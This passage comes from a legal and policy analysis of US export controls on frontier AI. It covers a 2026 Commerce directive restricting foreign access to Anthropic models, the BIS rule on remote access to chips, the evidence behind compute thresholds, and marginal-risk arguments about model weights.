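| They weigh development abroad, effects on development at home, and how well a control would limit the technology's spread | Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary |
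| The process includes notice to the public and a period for comment | The government invited no comment before the letter |
| When setting the level of control, Commerce considers which countries already face export restrictions and who the likely users are | The licence requirement covered every foreign person |

On 18 June 2026, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to identify every authority it was relying on and to say whether it had followed the interagency procedure (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

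The government can answer that section 4817 allows "interim controls" and gives a letter to a single company as an example. Such controls would be of little use if officials first had to finish a months-long consultation while anybody abroad could go on using the technology. The government could add that BIS consulted the public once, in November 2018, when it listed artificial intelligence among 14 broad categories that might contain emerging technologies.

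The wording favours the critics, though. The Commerce Secretary may impose controls, including interim ones, on technology "identified pursuant to" the interagency process. An interim control can therefore come before a regulation, but it is hard to see how it can come before the identification. A request for comments on all artificial intelligence, made years before either model existed, did not identify them. Section 4817 would also have been a challenger's best chance under *Changji*, because Congress wrote that the process "shall" include a comment period, which a judge looking for a clear command might accept as one.

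### A rule about military intelligence

Section 744.22(b) does not depend on the interagency process. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence services in China, Russia and a few other countries. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited this risk as his reason for a worldwide suspension.

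The mismatch is less absurd than it looks. The regulation covers diversion, so BIS can use it to control a shipment to a country that is not itself a concern, if the goods might be sent on from there. A diverted chip has to go through customs, whereas a Russian officer could use a Canadian's account without anything leaving Canada. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so any foreign account might have been a route to a hostile service. On this argument, the worldwide scope followed from how people access a model.

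Mayer Brown accepts part of BIS's argument. The firm wrote that the models' reported abilities gave BIS's view of the risk a factual basis in the public record, but that a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, had no precedent. BIS's reasoning would also support a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything, because foreign spies would like many American products and most sellers cannot rule out that a customer will pass one on. The regulation covers "specific exports", which means very little if it can include all exports of a product to everybody.

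The treatment of Anthropic's own foreign staff is the hardest part to defend. The company knew who they were, unlike anonymous customers who might be fronting for somebody else. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later in the second letter, so a narrower control was already available, at least for Mythos 5. Even so, under *Changji* a court might never have considered the issue.

The members of Congress also asked about section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA, which lets Commerce set up ways to inform people individually that they need a licence. That supports the use of letters in general, but it concerns how BIS gives notice and does not settle which activities count as exports.

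### Whether an answer is an export

Both of Lutnick's grounds depend on the assumption that a foreigner who sends a prompt to a computer in the United States and reads the reply has received an export. The Harvard Law Review called this an unsettled question.

ECRA covers the export of commodities, software and technology. Anthropic's users received no commodity and no copy of the model's software or weights, which leaves technology. The statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of something else. Mayer Brown pointed out that Lutnick did not identify the products for which Fable and Mythos were necessary. BIS's definition includes the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996, long before AI models of this kind existed.

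BIS had also advised companies for years that remote use was not an export. In 2009 it issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a company's question, on selling computing power over a network. Its central point was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Opinions in 2011 and 2014 took the same approach. On software, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could host a program on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a software licence key or controlled technology. All three opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

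The exception for code gives the government its best argument. A user who asks for working attack code and gets it has received software from the United States. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS may have meant to reach these dangerous outputs and not AI models in general. Anthropic cannot know in advance which prompts will produce such code, so BIS could argue that it had to require a license for all access. But the vast majority of replies contain no such code, and BIS's regulations generally don't cover information that is already public. Anthropic said that the flaws found in the incident that led to the directive were minor and already publicly known.

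ECRA also bars Commerce from using the statute against things that IEEPA's own exceptions protect. One of those exceptions covers "informational materials", such as publications, films and photographs. In October 2020 a federal judge in Pennsylvania relied on it to block the restrictions on TikTok, because people used the app to share such materials. A model's answers are information in the ordinary sense, but the Treasury has long read the exception to exclude material that does not yet exist when the transaction takes place, and a chatbot generates its answers on request.

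### Legion's lawsuit

A court nearly had to consider part of this question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion is American but has Canadian software developers who work from Canada, so the directive covered them. Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to set the directive aside, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its statutory authority, and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement during the case. Anthropic was not a party.

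Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. On 7 July Sawicki (2026) reported that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. Legion had wanted access to the models and had regained it. No judge ruled on whether an answer to a prompt is an export, whether section 4817 allows an interim control before an identification, or whether a rule on military intelligence can apply worldwide.

If Legion had continued its case, the government would probably have argued that there was nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes continue with such a case when the challenged conduct is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a ruling. Eighteen days is very short, but Legion would still have needed to show that it could expect to face the same conduct again. Lutnick's reservation in the second letter would have helped, but he wrote it four days before he withdrew everything. The directive therefore left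 no judicial precedent on either side, and BIS can claim the same power in another letter.

### The rule on remote access to chips

Five months later BIS adopted a general rule on a related activity, renting chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented time on them in other countries. A blog post in the National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power into China. On 15 November 2026 BIS released the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It was on public display the next day and took effect on 19 November.

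The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. "Knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable, and if the data centre will not supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows. The rule exempts computing for systems that only recommend products or content to users, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

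BIS also imposed a licence requirement on chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. BIS removed the classification for model weights when it formally rescinded the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. This ended its standing control on weights a few months after it had claimed, by letter, that mere use of a model was an export.

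BIS (2026) said in its press release that existing restrictions should not be open to circumvention "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The passage of the rule that Holland & Knight quotes adds the aim of stopping certain foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten national security and foreign policy.

#### Chips or services

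BIS's legal authority is strongest where chips leave the United States. Sending a chip from California to Malaysia is an export on any reading, and ECRA lets Commerce restrict exports for particular end uses. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* had already made the screening of remote users relevant to some chip licences. On this view, the 2009 opinion remains valid. Selling computing power is still not an export, but the seller needs American hardware, and BIS may ask what the hardware is for before it leaves.

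The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and later starts serving a Chinese AI company above the threshold, it needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. BIS treats the switch as an in-country transfer even though the chips have not moved. ECRA defines that term to include a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country. The data centre could reply that it has only changed customers and that its chips do the same work as before, but BIS's reading seems at least defensible, and under *Changji* that would probably be enough.

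WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of the rule. To the extent that the rule requires a licence for providing computing power itself, it departs from the 2009 advice. The provision on existing customers looks most open to legal challenge. Data centres that already supply significant computing power to the covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days if they want to continue, yet continuing as before involves no export and no change of end use. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which prohibition they would breach without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that those who do not get one "face future export restrictions". In practice, the sanction may be that the data centre cannot buy its next chips, over which BIS clearly has power.

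The blog post in the National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore still rent computing power from Virginia that it could no longer freely rent from Malaysia. That gap makes little sense if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese developers, but it does make sense if BIS was staying within a statute about exports. That explanation makes the June directive harder to understand, because Anthropic's foreign customers were also sending requests to a company in the United States and getting results back.

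#### What BIS says the old rules meant

BIS also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. A 2023 control, section 744.23(a)(3), restricts chips sent to third countries for companies with headquarters in China and similar places. BIS now reads it to cover a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is such a company, meaning the company takes more than half of the computing power. It has said that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

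Lawyers who advise the industry were surprised. According to Legal 500's summary, US export controls did not bar such access before November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the controls "arguably did not prevent" it, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as filling a gap. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

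BIS caused part of the confusion. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section, and BIS then chose not to enforce that rule's new requirements, so companies could not easily tell whether the older requirement still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS issued guidance in June 2026 confirming that the requirement covered companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever they operate.

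A court may review this reading of the 2023 control before it reviews the new rule, because ECRA's exceptions for penalties allow more judicial review of a penalty than of a rule. BIS would then have to defend a reading that it had not clearly stated in 2023 and that is hard to reconcile with its published advice. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if that reading would unfairly surprise people.

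### The bill that would have settled it

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The Senate has not passed it, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

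Critics treat the bill as close to an admission that ECRA does not already cover the activity. Congress described the bill as an expansion of ECRA, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had argued for it. The Supreme Court gave weight to similar history in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The Food and Drug Administration had told Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco, then claimed that power in 1996. The Court ruled against the agency, partly because Congress had passed several tobacco laws on the understanding that the agency's earlier position was right.

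The comparison is imperfect because Congress has not passed any law on the understanding that BIS lacks power over remote access. Courts usually read little into a bill that only one chamber has passed, and an agency may support a bill to confirm a power it thinks it already has. The bill is stronger evidence against the legal basis for the June directive, which regulated only remote use, than against the basis for a rule that mostly controls hardware.

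### Who made the finding

BIS wrote in its press release that the remote access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the White House National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called BIS's distancing itself from the rule unprecedented and thought it might point to a breakdown in coordination, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*, which drew on the South China Morning Post.

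The Treasury and Commerce departments had been quarrelling in public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about Commerce's delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese firms. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) quoted him as saying "Commerce has the pen". Two days later BIS announced that the Treasury had written its rule.

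Formally, the finding belongs to Commerce. ECRA gives its powers to the Commerce Secretary, who acts on the President's behalf and consults the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the heads of other agencies "as appropriate". The rule went out in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Consulting the Treasury would be normal, but the press release describes a process in which the official Congress chose to make the judgment signs one that others have made.

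The Supreme Court dealt with a similar complaint in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, who was facing deportation, said that the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" with his name on it before the immigration appeals board considered his case. The government's regulations required the board to use its own judgment. The Court held that Accardi should have the chance to prove that the board had merely followed the list.

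The government would answer that the comparison fails because Accardi's board had a duty to decide independently, whereas the Commerce Secretary exercises the President's power, and the President can direct him through the National Security Council. Judges also rarely ask who drafted a document that the right official signed. This answer would probably succeed, although it is a stronger defence of the council's direction than of the Treasury's drafting. The statement could also hurt BIS because courts often defer to the agency's technical expertise on chips and data centres, and BIS has disclaimed authorship of the explanation a court would have to trust.

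The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. No one seems to have sued over it as of early December 2026. A data centre that already serves Chinese customers would be a likely plaintiff, since its 90 days to obtain a licence end on 17 February.

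## Evidence that computing power leads to the harm

Even if a court accepted that BIS may license chips according to who rents them, BIS would still need evidence that renting them leads to some harm. In January 2025 it measured the danger by training operations, with a threshold of 10^26. In November 2026 it replaced that threshold with one of 12 million TPP of rented chips, roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100s. Operations measure how much computation went into a model, while TPP measures how fast a set of chips can compute, so the two thresholds are evidence about different harms.

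### Why BIS chose 10^26

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the January 2025 number in the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It started from two 2024 government reports. In the annual threat assessment, the Director of National Intelligence found that AI models could support military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Homeland Security reached a similar view about those weapons. As BIS described them, both reports were about what AI might make possible, and neither tied the danger to an amount of compute.

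BIS and technical experts from across the government determined that training compute was a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. BIS cited evidence "compiled by leading AI researchers", whom it did not name, and a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". It also pointed out that developers set a compute budget before they start training.

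That is weak support for the first step of the evidentiary link. A model can perform much better at translation without getting better at designing pathogens. The condition about a fixed architecture also matters a lot, because developers keep changing their architectures and training methods. BIS knew this, and wrote that published models lagged behind closed ones because proprietary algorithmic advances let closed developers get more capability out of the same compute.

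BIS gave a practical reason for choosing 10^26. People around the world already held the weights of models trained with less computing power, and foreign suppliers offered such models, so a control on them would have achieved nothing. BIS still wrote that these models had "shown concerning capabilities", and that government experts agreed the next generation would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. The threshold therefore marked the limit of what had been built by January 2025. It was decent evidence of where a control could still work, which is the last step of the evidentiary link, but poor evidence of where danger begins.

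The rule exempted closed models that were weaker than the best published model on widely used benchmarks, so the effective threshold would have risen as published models improved. The rule had no mechanism to lower the threshold automatically if models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations became more dangerous, although BIS promised to consider better measures.

### What happened to the proxy

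Models below the threshold of 10^26 operations became more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Even if BIS had kept and enforced the 2025 rule, Anthropic would not have needed a licence under it to export the weights of most of its 2026 models.

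Outsiders could not have worked this out. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic trained Mythos, its strongest line of models, with about 10^27 operations. Greenblatt inferred the figure from Anthropic's overall chip supply, and the article reports finding no reliable figures to check it against. Kaplan says that public estimates have typically been too high.

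Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take roughly 3 x 10^24 by December 2026, about a thirtieth as many. The rate is an average, and a developer benefits only from the methods it knows about. Even so, a compute threshold that matched the frontier two years ago is now probably too high by more than a factor of ten.

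The proxy can also fail between models of the same period. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it had used for the previous model, GPT-4.5. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of text.) Josh You of the research group Epoch AI believed that OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Coding ability is closely related to the cyberattack skills that officials fear. However, Transformer attributed the smaller run partly to a shortage of chips, and Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the earlier trend of larger training runs. Compute seems to predict capability fairly well over several years and several orders of magnitude, but quite badly when comparing two models on either side of a regulatory threshold.

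BIS's method of counting compute also left out the collection and curation of training data, though it included fine-tuning. A developer who distilled a stronger model, by training on its answers, would apparently not have had to count the compute used to produce those answers.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that nobody should treat a threshold as a measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using it as a first filter, because training compute is known to the developer before training begins, can be checked by outsiders, and costs little to calculate. Officials can then closely examine the models above the threshold. This is a good argument, but false alarms matter much less than misses in a first filter, and Kaplan's statement describes misses. The Diffusion Rule also used the number for more than filtering. For most of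 the world, BIS would have presumed that it should refuse a licence for weights above 10^26, and its only check on a model's capabilities was the comparison with published models.

AI companies hold most of the evidence for a better threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic published three measurements of its own development work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the company said they should make it easier to relate inputs such as compute to outputs such as capabilities, which suggests that even Anthropic had not worked out how the two are related. In November the evaluation group METR found, after seeing internal data, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic redacted much of the report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown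 Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that explaining the speed-up could show rivals how to go faster. Officials who wanted to revise a threshold would need much the same information.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The November 2026 threshold of 12 million total processing performance (TPP) measures chip capacity, so a reader has to assume a running time to estimate total computation. BIS did not convert the threshold into a number of chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) did. It takes 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed the threshold, but only 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s.

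An H100's TPP divided by 16 gives its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 990 trillion operations a second. A data centre just under the threshold therefore peaks at about 7.5 x 10^17 operations a second. Training never reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 40 per cent of peak, the chips perform 3 x 10^17 operations a second and need about 10.6 years to reach 10^26 operations. They need 14 years at 30 per cent and seven at 60 per cent. Eight-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for part of the work, could cut these times by up to half.

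Other training runs would take very different amounts of time on the same 757 chips. Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Transformer quotes You's estimate that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in its V3 technical report (2024) that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in TPP.

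| Training run | Size | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 threshold | 10^26 operations | 10.6 years |
| GPT-4, as reported | 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days | Nearly 3 years |
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2.8 million H800 hours | About 5 months |
| Performance that took 10^26 in January 2025, after sixfold yearly gains | About 3 x 10^24 operations | About 4 months |

The first and last rows describe roughly the same level of performance. A site just under the threshold could not complete a 10^26 run in any useful time, but a developer using the best current methods there might need only a few months to match what such a run achieved in early 2025.

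By arithmetic alone, fourteen such sites could finish a 10^26 run in about nine months, but they would have to work on one model and keep exchanging results. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), include digitally linked sites that share resources or balance workloads as a unified whole. Fourteen sites sharing a training run would almost certainly count as one, at 168 million TPP, and need a licence. Fourteen unlinked sites could train fourteen smaller models or run fourteen sets of copies, but could not train one large model.

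It is less clear whose use BIS counts towards the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the threshold as access for "a company", whereas WilmerHale and others write "companies". If BIS counts all of a data centre's covered customers together, ten Chinese start-ups could together exceed the threshold even if each rented little. If it counts them separately, a data centre could serve any number of Chinese customers as long as each stayed below the threshold.

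The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this kind of calculation itself in 2025, starting from the clusters that developers need for the largest models. The Diffusion Rule would have let an approved data centre company install up to 633 million TPP in a single country in the first quarter of 2025, rising to just over 5 billion in 2027. BIS believed that clusters of this size would be about a year behind the frontier. The 2025 figure equals about 40,000 H100s, which would finish a 10^26-operation training run in about 73 days. The new threshold is less than a fiftieth of the 2025 figure, so BIS cannot have derived it from the size of a frontier training cluster.

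WilmerHale calls the 12 million TPP threshold "notably low" and notes that the 2025 rule let exporters send a customer more than twice as much each year without a licence. That comparison is a little unfair to BIS, because the earlier allowance excluded customers headquartered in China. BIS had said since 2022 that China's military and intelligence services could benefit from even small quantities of advanced chips. Given that finding, it is surprising that BIS now allows the first 12 million TPP. BIS needs a reason for that figure, and Katten's summary doesn't report one.

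The most natural explanation is that the threshold is about running models. Suppose a model needs 10^12 operations to produce each token (a word or part of a word) and the chips run at a tenth of their peak speed. A site at the threshold would then produce 75,000 tokens a second, enough for several thousand AI agents working around the clock. That could matter a great deal for hacking or for reading intercepted messages, and the operator could download a strong model instead of training one. Running models also helps developers build new ones faster. Infobae reports that since August 2026 Claude has led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work. A finding about 12 million TPP could therefore rest on the large-scale use of existing models or on training somewhat behind the frontier, but not on the 2025 finding, which was about the next generation of frontier models.

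### Who would get the chips

Officials and commentators often conflate three ways that Chinese companies get compute. Some companies smuggle chips into China, some buy them through foreign subsidiaries, and some rent them abroad.

Evidence of chip smuggling is strong, but the quantities are very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

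The Diffusion Rule cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries to buy chips in a range of countries without controls, but the passage named no company. Renting is the best documented of the three, probably because most people thought it was legal. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Diffusion Rule came out, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google. He said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's total at the start of 2024. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes a reported case in which engineers from a Chinese company took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, trained models there on American chips and planned to take the models back to China.

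The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil rests on a finding about diversion, but accounts of that finding differ. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's reference to "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS found the risk unacceptable. Officials could support the comparative claim with trade figures and smuggling cases from other countries. Whether the risk is unacceptable also depends on how bad the harm would be and on the drawbacks of the control.

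Import figures alone would not prove smuggling or renting, because a country that builds many data centres will import many chips, whoever uses them. Patel thought that some of the Malaysian capacity belonged to Microsoft and Oracle, though he suspected that Oracle's share was largely for ByteDance. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for every export or transit of high-performance American AI chips. This could help to stop smuggling but would do nothing about renting, because rented chips stay in the country.

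The exception for American-owned recipients, whose suppliers must file monthly reports, makes sense if American companies are less likely to let chips disappear. It would make no sense in a control on renting, since the companies Patel cites as having rented to ByteDance were American. BIS was right to include no such exception in its separate control on remote access.

### What they would do with the chips

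When BIS first restricted these chips in October 2022, it determined that foreign militaries would use advanced AI to speed up their planning, logistics and decisions, and for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. There was some direct evidence that China's army wanted the hardware. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk and colleagues could identify 97 individual AI chips in the People's Liberation Army's public purchasing records, nearly all designed by American companies.

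Ninety-seven chips is far below the new threshold of 758 H100s, and most of them were much weaker than an H100. This evidence supports a ban on sales to the army at any quantity, which BIS already had, but it gives little support to a control that starts at that threshold and mainly affects commercial AI companies. For those companies, the harm occurs only if a civilian developer trains a model and the army or an intelligence service then uses it.

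BIS has been cautious in linking computing power to harm. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses in China and other embargoed countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) similarly describes the background to the November rule as official concern about Chinese military and intelligence users. After the TikTok case, a court might well find this inference reasonable, because Chinese law obliges companies to help the state with intelligence work. But it is still an inference about a company's conduct based on where it is headquartered. The remote access rule applies to every company whose ultimate parent is in China, whether or not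 it has ever worked for the military.

The exemption for recommender systems does narrow the control according to use. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify, so the control fits a concern about general-purpose models better than a blanket rule would.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

There is good evidence that a shortage of chips holds developers back. OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, by You's estimate, and a training run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000. In You's view, it "would be pretty irresponsible" to tie up so many for months, since OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments. A Chinese company with a tenth as many chips faces harder choices. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

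It is much harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits and that BIS did not ban until October 2023. This could mean that controls fail, since a Chinese lab built a strong model anyway, or only that loosely drawn controls fail. Chinese labs have since stayed within months of the best American models, but nobody has observed them under tight controls. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, Chinese companies rented the most advanced chips abroad until November 2026, and smugglers brought in more. If Chinese labs also caught up partly by distilling American models, their progress is even weaker evidence about chips.

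The new rule may also change how companies get computing power. The National Law Review post suggests that companies had little reason to smuggle chips into China while they could apparently rent the same computing power legally. Now that BIS has restricted renting, they have more reason to smuggle chips, or to design them in China and have a foreign foundry make them. BIS seems to have anticipated this, because the same rule tightens the conditions for foundries and adds the five-country requirement. Whether the controls reduce China's total compute therefore depends on how well BIS enforces the limits on renting, smuggling and foreign manufacture at the same time, and it published the rule only three weeks ago.

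The evidence can support a finding that controls put Chinese developers at some disadvantage, but not that they delay a particular military capability by a year.

### Selling strong chips to China

On 8 December 2025, the day the Texas prosecutors announced their smuggling case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS replaced its policy of denying licences for such chips with case-by-case review.

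Trump defended the sales by saying that they would support American jobs and manufacturing and that the deal excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Administration officials also argued that if American companies left the Chinese market, Huawei would take it over and use the revenue to catch up. ECRA provides some support for this argument because it treats American technological leadership as part of national security.

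The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also attached conditions to the sales in its January 2026 notice. The sales must not divert foundry capacity from American customers, the buyer must have sufficient security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) adds that exporters must require the recipients to screen their own customers. Only the security and screening conditions deal with misuse in China. The foundry condition protects American buyers, and the testing confirms that a chip is no faster than the seller says.

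A chip is just as useful to an army whether or not the Treasury takes a quarter of the price, so the payment doesn't affect the evidence about harm. Officials may have decided that the risk was tolerable without considering the money. But the money gives them a reason unrelated to risk to approve a sale, so an approval is weaker evidence that anyone judged the sale safe.

The sales do not flatly contradict the November rule, because purchases and rentals both need a licence and BIS reviews both case by case. A Chinese company could apply to buy 758 H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, and a Malaysian data centre could apply to rent the company the same number. The purchase looks more dangerous, because a Malaysian operator can cut off a customer and see roughly how much computing power it uses, while nobody in the United States can switch off a chip in Shanghai. If BIS approved purchases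 freely and refused rentals, it would have trouble explaining what harm it was trying to prevent.

According to the Huawei argument, Chinese companies might misuse the chips, but withholding them would not help much because the companies would buy from Huawei instead. If that is true of H200s in Shanghai, it is also true of H200s in Malaysia, and much of the case for restricting the rental disappears. BIS could answer that the November rule matters mainly for Blackwell chips, which Huawei cannot match and which the administration has not agreed to sell. But the rule's threshold counts 12 million TPP of H200s the same as 12 million TPP of Blackwells. ECRA also keeps individual licence decisions largely confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether BIS treats the two differently in practice.

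## Evidence that model weights or online access lead to the harm

Officials who defend the H200 sales argue that China would otherwise buy substitutes from Huawei. People who study the misuse of AI models make the same argument in terms of marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what other available tools already allow. For example, if a library book explains how to pick a lock as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot's marginal risk is close to zero.

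Marginal risk matters most for the last step of the evidentiary link, which is whether the control would reduce the harm. Suppose 100 hostile hackers would misuse a model, and 95 of them could do the same thing with another one. An official could truthfully find that the model helps hostile hackers, but banning it would stop only five of them. The ban might slow the other 95 if the substitute is worse or costs more.

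### Compared with what

The idea became common in AI policy in 2024, in arguments about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out a framework for it and concluded that there was not yet enough research to say how much such models added to the risk of cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse. Later that year the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which like BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, weighed marginal risks and benefits in a report that President Biden had ordered. The report focused on whether the government needed policies specifically for open-weight models, rather than broader measures against the same dangers, and advised against restricting the models at that time.

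Developers now use marginal risk to justify their own releases. When OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, for example by training it on hacking exercises. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2026) reports that the resulting model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI offers without releasing its weights, and perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the release would do little new harm.

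A model could help far more than a search engine but no more than rival models, so the result of an evaluation depends heavily on the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with public tools such as a search engine. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak as less serious if weaker AI models can already do what it makes possible.

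For a control on one model, the better baseline includes rival models, because hostile users would turn to them. But that baseline can hide gradual growth. If each of ten successive models adds a tenth to what the previous one allowed, no single release looks alarming, yet together they raise the total to about 2.6 times its starting level. An official worried about this growth would need a finding about all models above some level of capability, and a control that covered them all.

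### How much models help people do harm

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra success people have with a model's help. Most recent uplift studies concern biology or hacking, and their results differ so much that an official could support almost any finding by choosing one study.

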